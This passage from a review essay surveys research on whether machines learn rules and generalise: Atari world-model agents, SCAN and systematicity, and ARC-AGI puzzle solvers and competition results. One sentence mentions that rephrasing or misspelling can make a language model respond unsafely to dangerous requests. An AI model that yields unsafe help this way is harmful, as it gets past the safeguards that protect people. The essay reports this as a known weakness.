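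The mean scores make the programs look better than they are, because a few games that reward fast reactions can raise the mean a lot. EfficientZero scored more than 1,400 percent on Breakout, and that one game accounts for over a quarter of its mean. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) also notes that the benchmark's games are deterministic, so an agent may be able to do well by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before.

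An agent evidently doesn't need a world model of any kind to learn these games efficiently. BBF is model-free, yet its median is far above Dreamer 3's, and it beats every other agent in the table on Frostbite. However, the agent with the best median does have a world model.

*DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes a world-model agent with a mean score of 157 percent and a median of 71 percent. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 110 percent from a single model for all 26 games, close to the 114 percent of STORM, which learns each game separately. The single model is less narrow, but it still had to practise every game it was tested on. *JEDI* (2026) applies LeCun's approach to the same benchmark.

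### Whether the model has to consist of rules

A model of a game can be useful without explicit rules. EfficientZero plans with a model made only of network weights, and Dreamer 4 improved by practising inside such a model. AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks in XLand without a written theory.

Explicit rules have two practical advantages. A rule about green objects applies to every green object as soon as the agent learns it, so one or two collisions can be enough to learn how they all behave. The agent can also reuse its rules for new goals and layouts. LeWorldModel has part of this second advantage because it can be given a new goal as a picture, but no single picture could specify a goal such as beating a friend by a small margin. EMPA's planner could handle many such goals with little change, though Tsividis and colleagues did not test this.

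EMPA's rules don't account for all of its speed. When the researchers kept the rules but replaced its deliberate exploration with random actions, or removed parts of its planner, EMPA failed on many games, about as often as Double DQN. It also started with objects already identified, and Dubey's experiment suggests that this knowledge helps people a great deal. Tsividis and colleagues themselves say that systems with less built-in structure might do as well.

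The EMPA experiment could not settle whether explicit rules learn faster than neural world models, because both deep learners it tested were model-free. A better test would train a neural world model on many other games, then give it EMPA's list of objects and way of exploring, and start it on the same 90 games. If it still needed far more actions than EMPA, that would be good evidence for explicit rules. The current evidence for claim (b) is that learned rules can produce human-like speed within one family of games when people supply the right concepts in advance.

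## Whether neural networks learn rules for combining words

EMPA could apply what it learned about one green object to all the others because its designers gave it a language for writing general rules. The dispute over whether an ordinary neural network can learn such rules from examples alone is older than EMPA and is mostly about human language. Someone who knows what "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" mean will understand "jump twice" the first time they hear it. This is an example of systematicity, in which the ability to understand one combination of words brings with it the ability to understand others made from the same parts.

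### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind is not a neural network. They based their argument on systematicity, the fact that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and anyone who can think the first thought can think the second. A tourist who has only memorised a phrase book, by contrast, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

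Their explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, have reusable parts. If the mind has symbols for John, the girl and loving, and rules for arranging them, it can form both thoughts or neither. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticising, one unit might stand for a whole thought, with no structural relation to the unit for the reversed thought. Such a network could have gaps anywhere, so it might infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two people or four people going there, but not from one about three. Training might happen to fill all the gaps, but the network's design would not explain why every human mind lacks them.

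A later paper, *Systematicity redux*, states the resulting dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of thought, while one that explains it by implementing a system of symbols only describes the hardware and is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the circuits of an ordinary computer are also a network of simple switches, yet the computer runs programs that manipulate symbols.

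A network that implemented symbols would be a success for an engineer, even if it were a defeat for a psychologist who hoped that networks would replace symbols. If a network learned to form symbols and combine them by rule, it would have much of what critics of deep learning say is missing, and it might have learned this through training and scale. In that case claim (b), that a machine which learned rules and models would reach human level, would not be an argument against scaling. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement symbols, so their argument leaves open whether training will produce one that does.

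In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations. Nobody could yet test whether a network would develop such representations unaided on anything like a real language.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the thought experiment into a test called SCAN. A network has to translate commands into sequences of actions. The 13 words of SCAN make 20,910 different commands, and each has exactly one right answer. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left":

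1. "After" means that the second half comes first, so start with "walk around left".
2. "Around left" means turning left and doing the action, four times over.
3. "Opposite left" means turning left twice and then doing the action.

```
LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK   (walk around left)
LTURN LTURN JUMP                              (jump opposite left)
```

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of a recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time and then outputs the actions one at a time. They also varied which commands they held back for the test.

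| Commands held back for the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions (training went up to 22) | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" (training had "turn left" only by itself) | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" (training had "jump" only by itself) | 1.2% |

The networks were good at recombining familiar pieces. One of them scored about 93 percent on a random test after training on only 4 percent of the commands. But they could hardly combine "jump" with other words, although they had been trained on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. "Turn left" was easier because its action also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained on longer sequences that contain it. Even there, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter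 "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test may be unfair because, as Lake and Baroni acknowledged, nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With eight combinations the score rose to 38 percent, and with 32 it rose to 88 percent. The networks could generalise, but they did so gradually, whereas a learner that had the rule would need no further examples.

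Lake and Baroni found a similar result in a small translation experiment. They trained a network on the invented sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation, repeated 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight sentences such as "you are daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions. This helps explain why networks need so much data. They must be trained on a new word in many settings, while a person can use it anywhere after hearing it once.

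Other researchers questioned the test or improved the networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so a high score might prove less than it seems to. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results from a network designed for this purpose, though such a design builds in part of the answer. Convolutional networks also did better, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

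### Practice on invented languages

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni tried changing the training instead of the network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, call their method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training on many small learning problems, so that the network gets better at learning. Each problem here is a tiny invented language in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on the neighbouring words. In the language they used to test people, for example:

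```
dax = RED    wif = GREEN    lug = BLUE
dax fep          = RED RED RED        (repeat three times)
wif blicket dax  = GREEN RED GREEN    (put the first colour on both sides)
dax kiki lug     = BLUE RED           (swap the two sides)
```

To translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a learner first works out that "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN, then swaps it with BLUE to get BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. Training goes as follows:

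1. A program makes up a language at random, with four colour words and three operations.
2. The network receives a new phrase to translate, followed by 14 example phrases with their translations. All of this arrives as a single input.
3. The network writes a translation, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to bring it closer to the target.
4. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words mean different things. There are 100,000 of these languages in all.

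Memorising what "dax" means doesn't help, because the meaning soon changes. The network can do well only by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them. Its weights stay fixed during the test, as AdA's did in XLand, so it can learn about the new language only from the examples it is given. The network was an ordinary transformer with only 1.4 million parameters and no added components for handling symbols.

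Lake and Baroni gave the same test language to 25 people, who learned it in stages over about 23 minutes.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave every word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" that failed to swap the order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

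These results come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with the network picking answers at random according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

The similarity in errors is less impressive than the similarity in scores. In step 3 the target was sometimes a typical human mistake instead of the correct translation, and Lake and Baroni matched the proportions to those they had observed in people. A symbolic model that knew the rules and made the same kinds of mistake predicted people's answers about as well. The network had a clearer advantage in predicting how 29 other people guessed the meanings of phrases without seeing any examples. After training on some of these people's guesses, it predicted the others' guesses better than the symbolic model did.

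The method also solved the "jump" test. When Lake and Baroni kept swapping the meanings of SCAN's words during training, the error rate fell to 0.22 percent. A similar transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 percent wrong, so the newer type of network was not enough by itself. But Lake and Baroni's network failed on every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than it had practised. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas.

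### Whether the practice was too close to the test

Lake and Baroni designed the stream of languages to reward the skill they then tested. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, checked how far that skill extends. They used a version of the network trained only on correct answers, so its errors can't come from imitating human errors.

They kept the test language and made up 100 new phrases, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could translate "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", where "zup" is a colour word that the examples show only by itself. But when "wif" replaced the first "zup", it gave the intended answer in only 46 percent of cases, or 64 percent if the examples were shuffled. Accepting a second possible reading of the phrase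 raises these figures to 70 and 86 percent. Accuracy also depended on the colours, although they are arbitrary. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62 percent of the time when the new colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow.

The network also learned only the kinds of rules it had practised. It could learn a word meaning "repeat *n* times" for any *n* from two to eight, because its training had covered that range, but not a word meaning "repeat nine times", or even one that left a colour unchanged. New networks that Goodale and Mascarenhas trained without any fourfold repetition could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that such systems succeed, if at all, only within a very narrow meta-learning set-up.

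Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases, and people also make many mistakes on this task. But an adult who had learned words for "three times" and "five times" would almost certainly be able to learn one for "four times". Like KataGo with its rings of stones, the network had not learned the simple rule that a person would state.

Lake and Baroni's best reply is that people may also learn to be systematic through practice. Young children can't combine operations the way adults can, and they get better at learning words as they grow. Mathematics, logic and programming take years of schooling. Lake and Baroni admit that children don't grow up translating thousands of invented languages into coloured circles, but children do constantly practise using new words in new sentences.

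This is a good answer to the objection that a skill doesn't count if it was trained, but it does not account for the difference in range between people and the network. The people in the experiment brought their ability from ordinary life to an unfamiliar task with circles and got most of the answers right. The network had practised this exact format on 100,000 languages, 50 times each, and could not take in a word from outside its fixed vocabulary. Lake and Baroni themselves say that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle problems unlike those it practised on.

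A much wider range of practice might help, and large language models have had it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored only 58 percent on Lake and Baroni's task, but that score is weak evidence about 2026 models.

### Whether anyone still needs symbols to explain thought

By 2025 Lake was among the researchers arguing that the old evidence no longer shows that the mind uses symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models now do many of the things that only symbol systems were supposed to do. These models write computer code, and can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave about two-thirds of its sentences a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

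Griffiths and colleagues distinguish the problem a mind solves from the mechanism that solves it. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how they do it. Similarly, grammar and logic might describe the problems people face, while the brain solves them with something more like a neural network, which only approximates the rules. This proposal weakens one argument for claim (a), because people's skill at combining ideas no longer shows that they have symbols in their heads. It affects the table-setting experiments less, because their evidence is a particular pattern of difficulty.

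They concede that the networks learned from language, code and mathematics, all symbolic systems that people made, and that the gap between networks and people has narrowed but not closed. A change of tone or a misspelling can still make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the challenge was to explain the behaviour as well as reproduce it. If a language had only four sentences, a mind could store them as a list and use them perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than only some. They are right that the original challenge asked for such an explanation. For someone building a machine, the behaviour matters more, though an explanation would help to predict where the machine will fail.

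McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbols inside seven language models, including Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. They started from an idea that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A network represents words as lists of numbers. If it simply added up the lists for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the total would be the same for "dogs chase cats". Smolensky's solution is to multiply each word's numbers by numbers that stand for its role in the sentence, and only then add:

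```
representation = W × (sum of word ⊗ role) + b
```

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid. W and b rescale and shift the result. Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the grids are:

```
cats chase dogs:   1 3      dogs chase cats:   3 1
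                   2 1                         1 2
```

The order of the words now makes a difference, and the network can recover which animal did the chasing.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the representations inside each network, then replaced those representations with the equation's output, and the networks' behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a single part of a representation. When GPT-OSS was given "The spy helped the clever poet", they moved "clever" from the object's role to the subject's, and the model continued as if the sentence had described a clever spy. Changing the 3 to an 8 inside its representation of −2 + 3 × −4 changed its answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended 90 percent of the time.

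This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training produces something like symbols, because the edits show that the model uses the structure. But the figure was 90 percent rather than 100, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks are only approximately symbolic. The networks therefore fall between the two sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, since they have structured representations but do not implement an exact symbol system. The tasks were also simple enough that a short program could do them perfectly.

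A network with structured representations can still fail on new combinations of words. In a 2020 study that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made errors when it was the object. A network may develop the right structure only for combinations that occur in its training data. If so, a large language model might look systematic mainly because its training data contains so many combinations.

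According to Griffiths and colleagues, a person hears or reads perhaps 10 million to 100 million words while learning a language. Language models train on trillions, and models trained on only as many words as a person encounters are much less capable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a learner with so little data might need some inborn disposition towards symbols, even though a network with far more data can do without one.

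## Grid puzzles with hidden rules: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

To test whether a machine can learn a new rule, researchers need rules it has never practised, because a language model's training data contain so many combinations of words. Chollet published such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

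### Why Chollet does not measure skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can raise that skill by adding hand-written knowledge or training data. He imagines a program that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, although it barely generalises.

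Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a more general ability to learn it. A system's skill can come from prior knowledge or experience, so Chollet's measure, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency, accounts for both. He would apply it to tasks that matter to people, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points on a map, but when psychologists ask for the longest, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

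His formula, slightly simplified, is:

```
intelligence = average over tasks of:
    value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

- Value is how much people care about the task, and skill is the level that the system has to reach.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again each time it comes up.
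- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet's wording describes it as the share that training explains, but his equation measures the share that training does *not* explain.

The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets partial credit.

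Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Suppose a task's shortest solution is 100 lines long. The system's starting knowledge supplies 40 of them, so its priors are 0.4, and training supplies another 20, so its experience is 0.2. The remaining 40 lines make the generalisation difficulty 0.4. With value and skill both set to 1, the task contributes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. A slower learner that needs the same information repeatedly, for a total experience of 5.6, gets 0.4 / (0.4 + 5.6), or about 0.07, for the same final skill. A program that has the whole solution at the start gets zero, because it has nothing left to generalise.

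The formula is more useful as an argument than as a measure. No general method can find the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate a real system's score. Chollet acknowledged that his puzzles do not measure generalisation difficulty, and that he had not established whether a high score predicts success at anything else.

Others doubt the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by the word can be reduced to this ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

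### From examples to an answer

The following puzzle is much smaller than most real ones. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and the dots are background.

```
Example 1      . . . . .          . . . . .
               R . . . B    ->    . . . R B
               . . . . .          . . . . .
```

Example 2      . R . B .          . . R B .
               . . . . .    ->    . . . . .
               . . . . .          . . . . .

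Example 3      . . B . .          . . B . .
               . . . . .    ->    . . R . .
               . . R . .          . . . . .

Test           . . . . .
               B . . . R    ->    ?
               . . . . .
```

In the first example, red might move three cells to the right, or it might move right until it meets blue. It moves only one cell in the second example, which rules out a fixed distance. In the third it moves up, so the direction isn't fixed either. The simplest rule left is that red moves in a straight line towards blue and stops when they touch. The answer is:

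```
. . . . .
B R . . .
. . . . .
```

Red never moves left in the examples, so a solver that imitated the most similar example would get the test wrong.

ARC grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and a puzzle has about three examples. The solver must get the answer grid's size and every cell in it right. It now gets two attempts, though Chollet originally allowed three.

Chollet tried to make the comparison between people and machines fair by requiring only core knowledge. A solver needs to know that objects hold together, persist when hidden and affect each other by contact. It should also be able to count and compare small numbers, and recognise lines, symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside. Some puzzles are easier if the solver imagines an object with a goal, such as a line finding its way round obstacles. None of the puzzles requires language or facts about the world.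 Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled what people know innately, and that his account of core knowledge may be imperfect.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every puzzle. Ordinary test-takers do less well. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested more than 1,700 people online on the 800 public puzzles, allowing three attempts per puzzle. On average, people solved 76 percent of the training puzzles and 64 percent of the harder evaluation puzzles. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were each solved by at least one person.

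For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not that a typical person would score 100 percent. A machine that scores 90 percent may therefore already be better than most people at these puzzles.

Scores also depend on which set of puzzles a system was tested on. Anyone can download the public sets. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, keeps a private set for systems that run offline and a "semi-private" set for commercial models. It has never published the semi-private set, but it has to send those puzzles to companies' servers to test their models.

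### Search over hand-written operations

Chollet suggested treating the puzzles as program synthesis, and the winner of the first public competition did so in 2020. This entrant, who competed on the contest site Kaggle as "icecuber", wrote a large collection of grid operations, such as cropping the grid to one object, reflecting it or keeping only the largest shape. The program then worked roughly as follows:

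1. Apply every operation to the example inputs.
2. Apply further operations to the results, building up chains.
3. Keep the chains that turn every example input into the correct output.
4. Run the best of these chains on the test grid.

The method solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles. It can only find short rules, because 100 operations already give 100 million possible chains of four. It also depends on its author having thought of the right operations, just as EMPA depended on a language written for its games. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score was only 33 percent when the 2024 competition opened.

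### Language models that answer at once

In the meantime, making language models enormously larger had brought only slow progress on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 when it wrote out the answer grid directly, and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. GPT-4.5, a still larger model from early 2025, reached about 10 percent. This comparison is close to the test of claim (c) set out at the start.

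Part of the difficulty may have been perceiving the grids. A language model receives a grid as a line of text, so two cells that touch vertically are far apart in the input.

These models could also solve more puzzles than their direct answers suggested. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He kept the programs that reproduced the examples, had the model revise some promising failures, and took a vote among the surviving programs' answers. This solved about 50 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, and each doubling of the number of programs added roughly 3 percentage points. The model's weights were unchanged, but it now proposed explicit rules and a computer checked them.

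### Training on the puzzle itself

The 2024 competition went to test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights for each puzzle before answering it. Three examples are too few to train on directly, so the solver makes more:

1. Hide the answer to one example, and have the network predict it from the other two. Repeat this with each example in turn.
2. Rotate and reflect the grids, and swap their colours, to get many more versions of the same exercise.
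3. Train the network briefly on these versions.
4. Have it answer several rotated or recoloured versions of the test grid, turn the answers back and choose the one they best support.
5. Restore the original weights before starting the next puzzle.

For the puzzle with the red and blue cells, step 2 would produce a version in which red moves left, so the network would practise the case that the original examples leave out. This works because rotating a grid seldom changes the type of rule, a small piece of core knowledge about geometry that the designers have supplied through the training data.

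A team called the ARChitects won the competition with 53.5 percent. Another team scored 55.5 percent but was ineligible for the prize because it did not release its code. Test-time training also addresses Sutton's main complaint about language models, which is that their weights stay fixed. But the network discards what it learned from each puzzle before starting the next.

### o3 and the price of thinking

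In December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for o3, the reasoning model in which Chollet saw the first signs of fluid intelligence. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3's test-time reasoning, in which it could try an idea, reach a contradiction and start again. The model scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5 percent with 1,024.

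The cheaper setting cost about $20 a puzzle. The other used 172 times as much computation. At the same rate, that would cost more than $3,400 a puzzle, and later estimates were higher. The extra computation raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. OpenAI had also trained o3 on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, but it means o3 was familiar with the format.

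Results on ARC-AGI-2 showed that this was far from a general solution. Its puzzles more often combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context. When it came out in March 2025, language models that answered directly scored about zero, and reasoning models scored below 10 percent. The next month, OpenAI publicly released a version of o3 that used much less computation than the December version. It scored at most 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

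### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the main idea of 2025. A system proposes a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples, uses the errors to improve it and repeats. The solution can be a Python program, a rule in plain English or the weights of a network. They mention the entrants Jeremy Berman, who evolved rules written in English, and Eric Pang, whose program wrote Python and added useful pieces to a library for later puzzles. Another system, SOAR, made a language model better at proposing and repairing programs by training it on its own attempts. SOAR needed neither a hand-written set of operations nor a collection of solutions.

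The company Poetiq built a loop around commercial models. As The Decoder describes it, the loop has a model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, fixes any errors and combines several independent runs. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the loop raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Poetiq acknowledged that this solver was specific to ARC-AGI but said the system behind it was meant for general use.

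Competition entries had far less computation. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won in 2025 with 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, at about $0.20 per puzzle. According to NVIDIA, the team used a 4-billion-parameter model and combined test-time training with a large amount of synthetic data. The ARChitects came second with 16.53 percent.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches, found systems with similar accuracy that differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. A score alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition, which counts the information a system needs in order to learn. Price doesn't quite measure this either, because a cheap model may have got most of that information in earlier training.

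### Very small networks

Some of the most surprising results came from networks with a tiny fraction of a language model's parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, while NVARC's model has about 570 times as many. The Tiny Recursive Model stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. The same network performs every step, so the model can reason for longer without more parameters.

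CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, has just 76,000 parameters and never trains on other puzzles. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network and searches for about 20 minutes for the shortest description of the grids. A description that captures the rule is shorter than one that lists every cell. The same network then fills in the missing answer.

Others have built on these results. Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports a modified Tiny Recursive Model and cites URM, a larger related model trained for twice as long.

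| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified version (2026) | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The URM figures are for one attempt per puzzle, whereas the simplified version had two. These results count against the view that solving the puzzles requires a huge store of knowledge, because the networks learned only from coloured grids. They also show that a system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 while being extremely narrow, since none of these networks could answer a question in English or play chess.

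### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize set the target for its grand prize at 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, within Kaggle's limits on computation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent, almost four times the previous year's winning score. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not have queried a stronger commercial model.

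The computing limit makes this more impressive. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs and scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. It gives the computing limit as four graphics processors for twelve hours. That works out to about 12 minutes on one processor for each of the 240 semi-private and private puzzles. o3 needed thousands of dollars' worth of computation per puzzle for a similar score on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

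In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap still needed fundamental science and new ideas. Less than a year later, several teams had closed both gaps, at least if efficiency means computing cost. These teams could use much better open models than the 2025 entrants, and improving those models had required a great deal of training elsewhere. But small systems improved too. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard.

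Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but doesn't describe how Chen's system works. The score alone cannot show whether the system succeeded because of explicit rules.

### Stating the rule or drawing the answer

The methods so far use either induction or transduction. Inductive solvers, such as Greenblatt's, state a rule as a program and then run it. Transductive solvers, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, output the answer grid without stating a rule. If claim (b) is right that machines need explicit rules, induction should have a clear advantage.

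Wen-Ding Li and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They wrote programs that solve some of the training puzzles, then had a language model vary and recombine the programs to make many new puzzles. They trained two copies of the same network on these puzzles, one to write a program from the examples and the other to produce the output grid.

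Each approach solved around 40 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, but they often solved different ones, and together they solved about 57 percent. The program writer was better at exact operations such as counting, and at puzzles that combine several ideas. The other network was better when the rule depended on a looser visual judgement that is hard to put into code, such as which shapes count as the same kind of thing.

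Programs have an advantage over grids because the solver can test a program on the examples and discard it if it fails. It can't check a grid this way because it doesn't have the right answer. But an incorrect program can also pass. If the puzzle with the red and blue cells had only its first example, "move three cells to the right" would pass. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver that gets the right answer has learned a rule it can reuse.

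AlexNot, which contains no neural network, is the purest example of the rule-stating approach. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for programs that compress a puzzle's examples, meaning that they account for the grids accurately and briefly. It makes small changes to candidate programs and keeps the better ones, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns such as objects and symmetry. AlexNot keeps many programs rather than one and weighs up their answers.

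AlexNot solved 16 of ARC-AGI-2's 120 public evaluation puzzles, or 13.33 percent. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, less than one five-thousandth of NVARC's cost per puzzle. Case and Danger point out that AlexNot's score is similar to those of the top three entries of 2025, but the comparison is rough because those entries were scored on the private puzzles.

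Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's neural solver and scored 31.53 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03 percent, but part of the difference may again come from the puzzles. The result fits Li's finding that the two kinds of solver succeed on different puzzles. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* goes further and concludes from the success of hybrid systems that high performance *requires* representations built from reusable parts. That seems too strong, because successful entries combined many techniques, and a survey of finished systems cannot easily separate what each technique contributed.

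### Training data that came to resemble the tests

Chollet wrote in 2019 that generating unlimited practice material should not be enough to get a good score. He hoped that making every puzzle by hand would prevent this, but it did not, because language models became good at writing new puzzles. Li's networks learned from such puzzles, and according to the survey, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24 percent.

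There is also good evidence that ARC data ended up in the training data of commercial models. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses to display those numbers. The puzzle itself provided almost no basis for guessing them.

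The model could have learned the colours without ever encountering a hidden puzzle, since the public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with many discussions of how to solve them. Its knowledge of the colours therefore does not mean that it had memorised the answers. Chollet and colleagues worry instead that if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model with enough practice on the public set may do well on the hidden set without being able to handle anything much less familiar. They believe that this has happened with both tests, but can't tell whether the companies did it deliberately or how much it raised the scores.

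Vakde says that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. If so, the test measures whether a solver can recombine familiar concepts, not whether it can form new ones. ARC Prize partly intended this, since it designed the training puzzles to teach the necessary core knowledge. Recombining familiar concepts from three examples is still a real ability, which language models without test-time computation mostly lacked, but it is weaker than the extreme generalisation that Chollet attributes to people.

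### Whose prediction came true

Chollet was right about larger pretrained models that answer at once. Years of scaling raised their ARC-AGI-1 scores from 0 to about 10 percent, while smaller systems that searched or adjusted their weights passed 50 percent. The distinction is less clear in later models. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, a few lines of text, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro may have learned to solve some puzzles almost immediately, or it may have been trained on very similar ones.

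The opposing forecast, that language models would soon solve the puzzles, also did well. In June 2024 Patel asked Chollet what it would mean if a model reached about 80 percent within a year. Chollet doubted that one would, and said the method would matter because a model could reach that score by training on millions of similar puzzles. Six months later o3 scored 87.5 percent. It was still a language model, and OpenAI had improved it with more reinforcement learning and computation, largely as supporters of scaling had expected.

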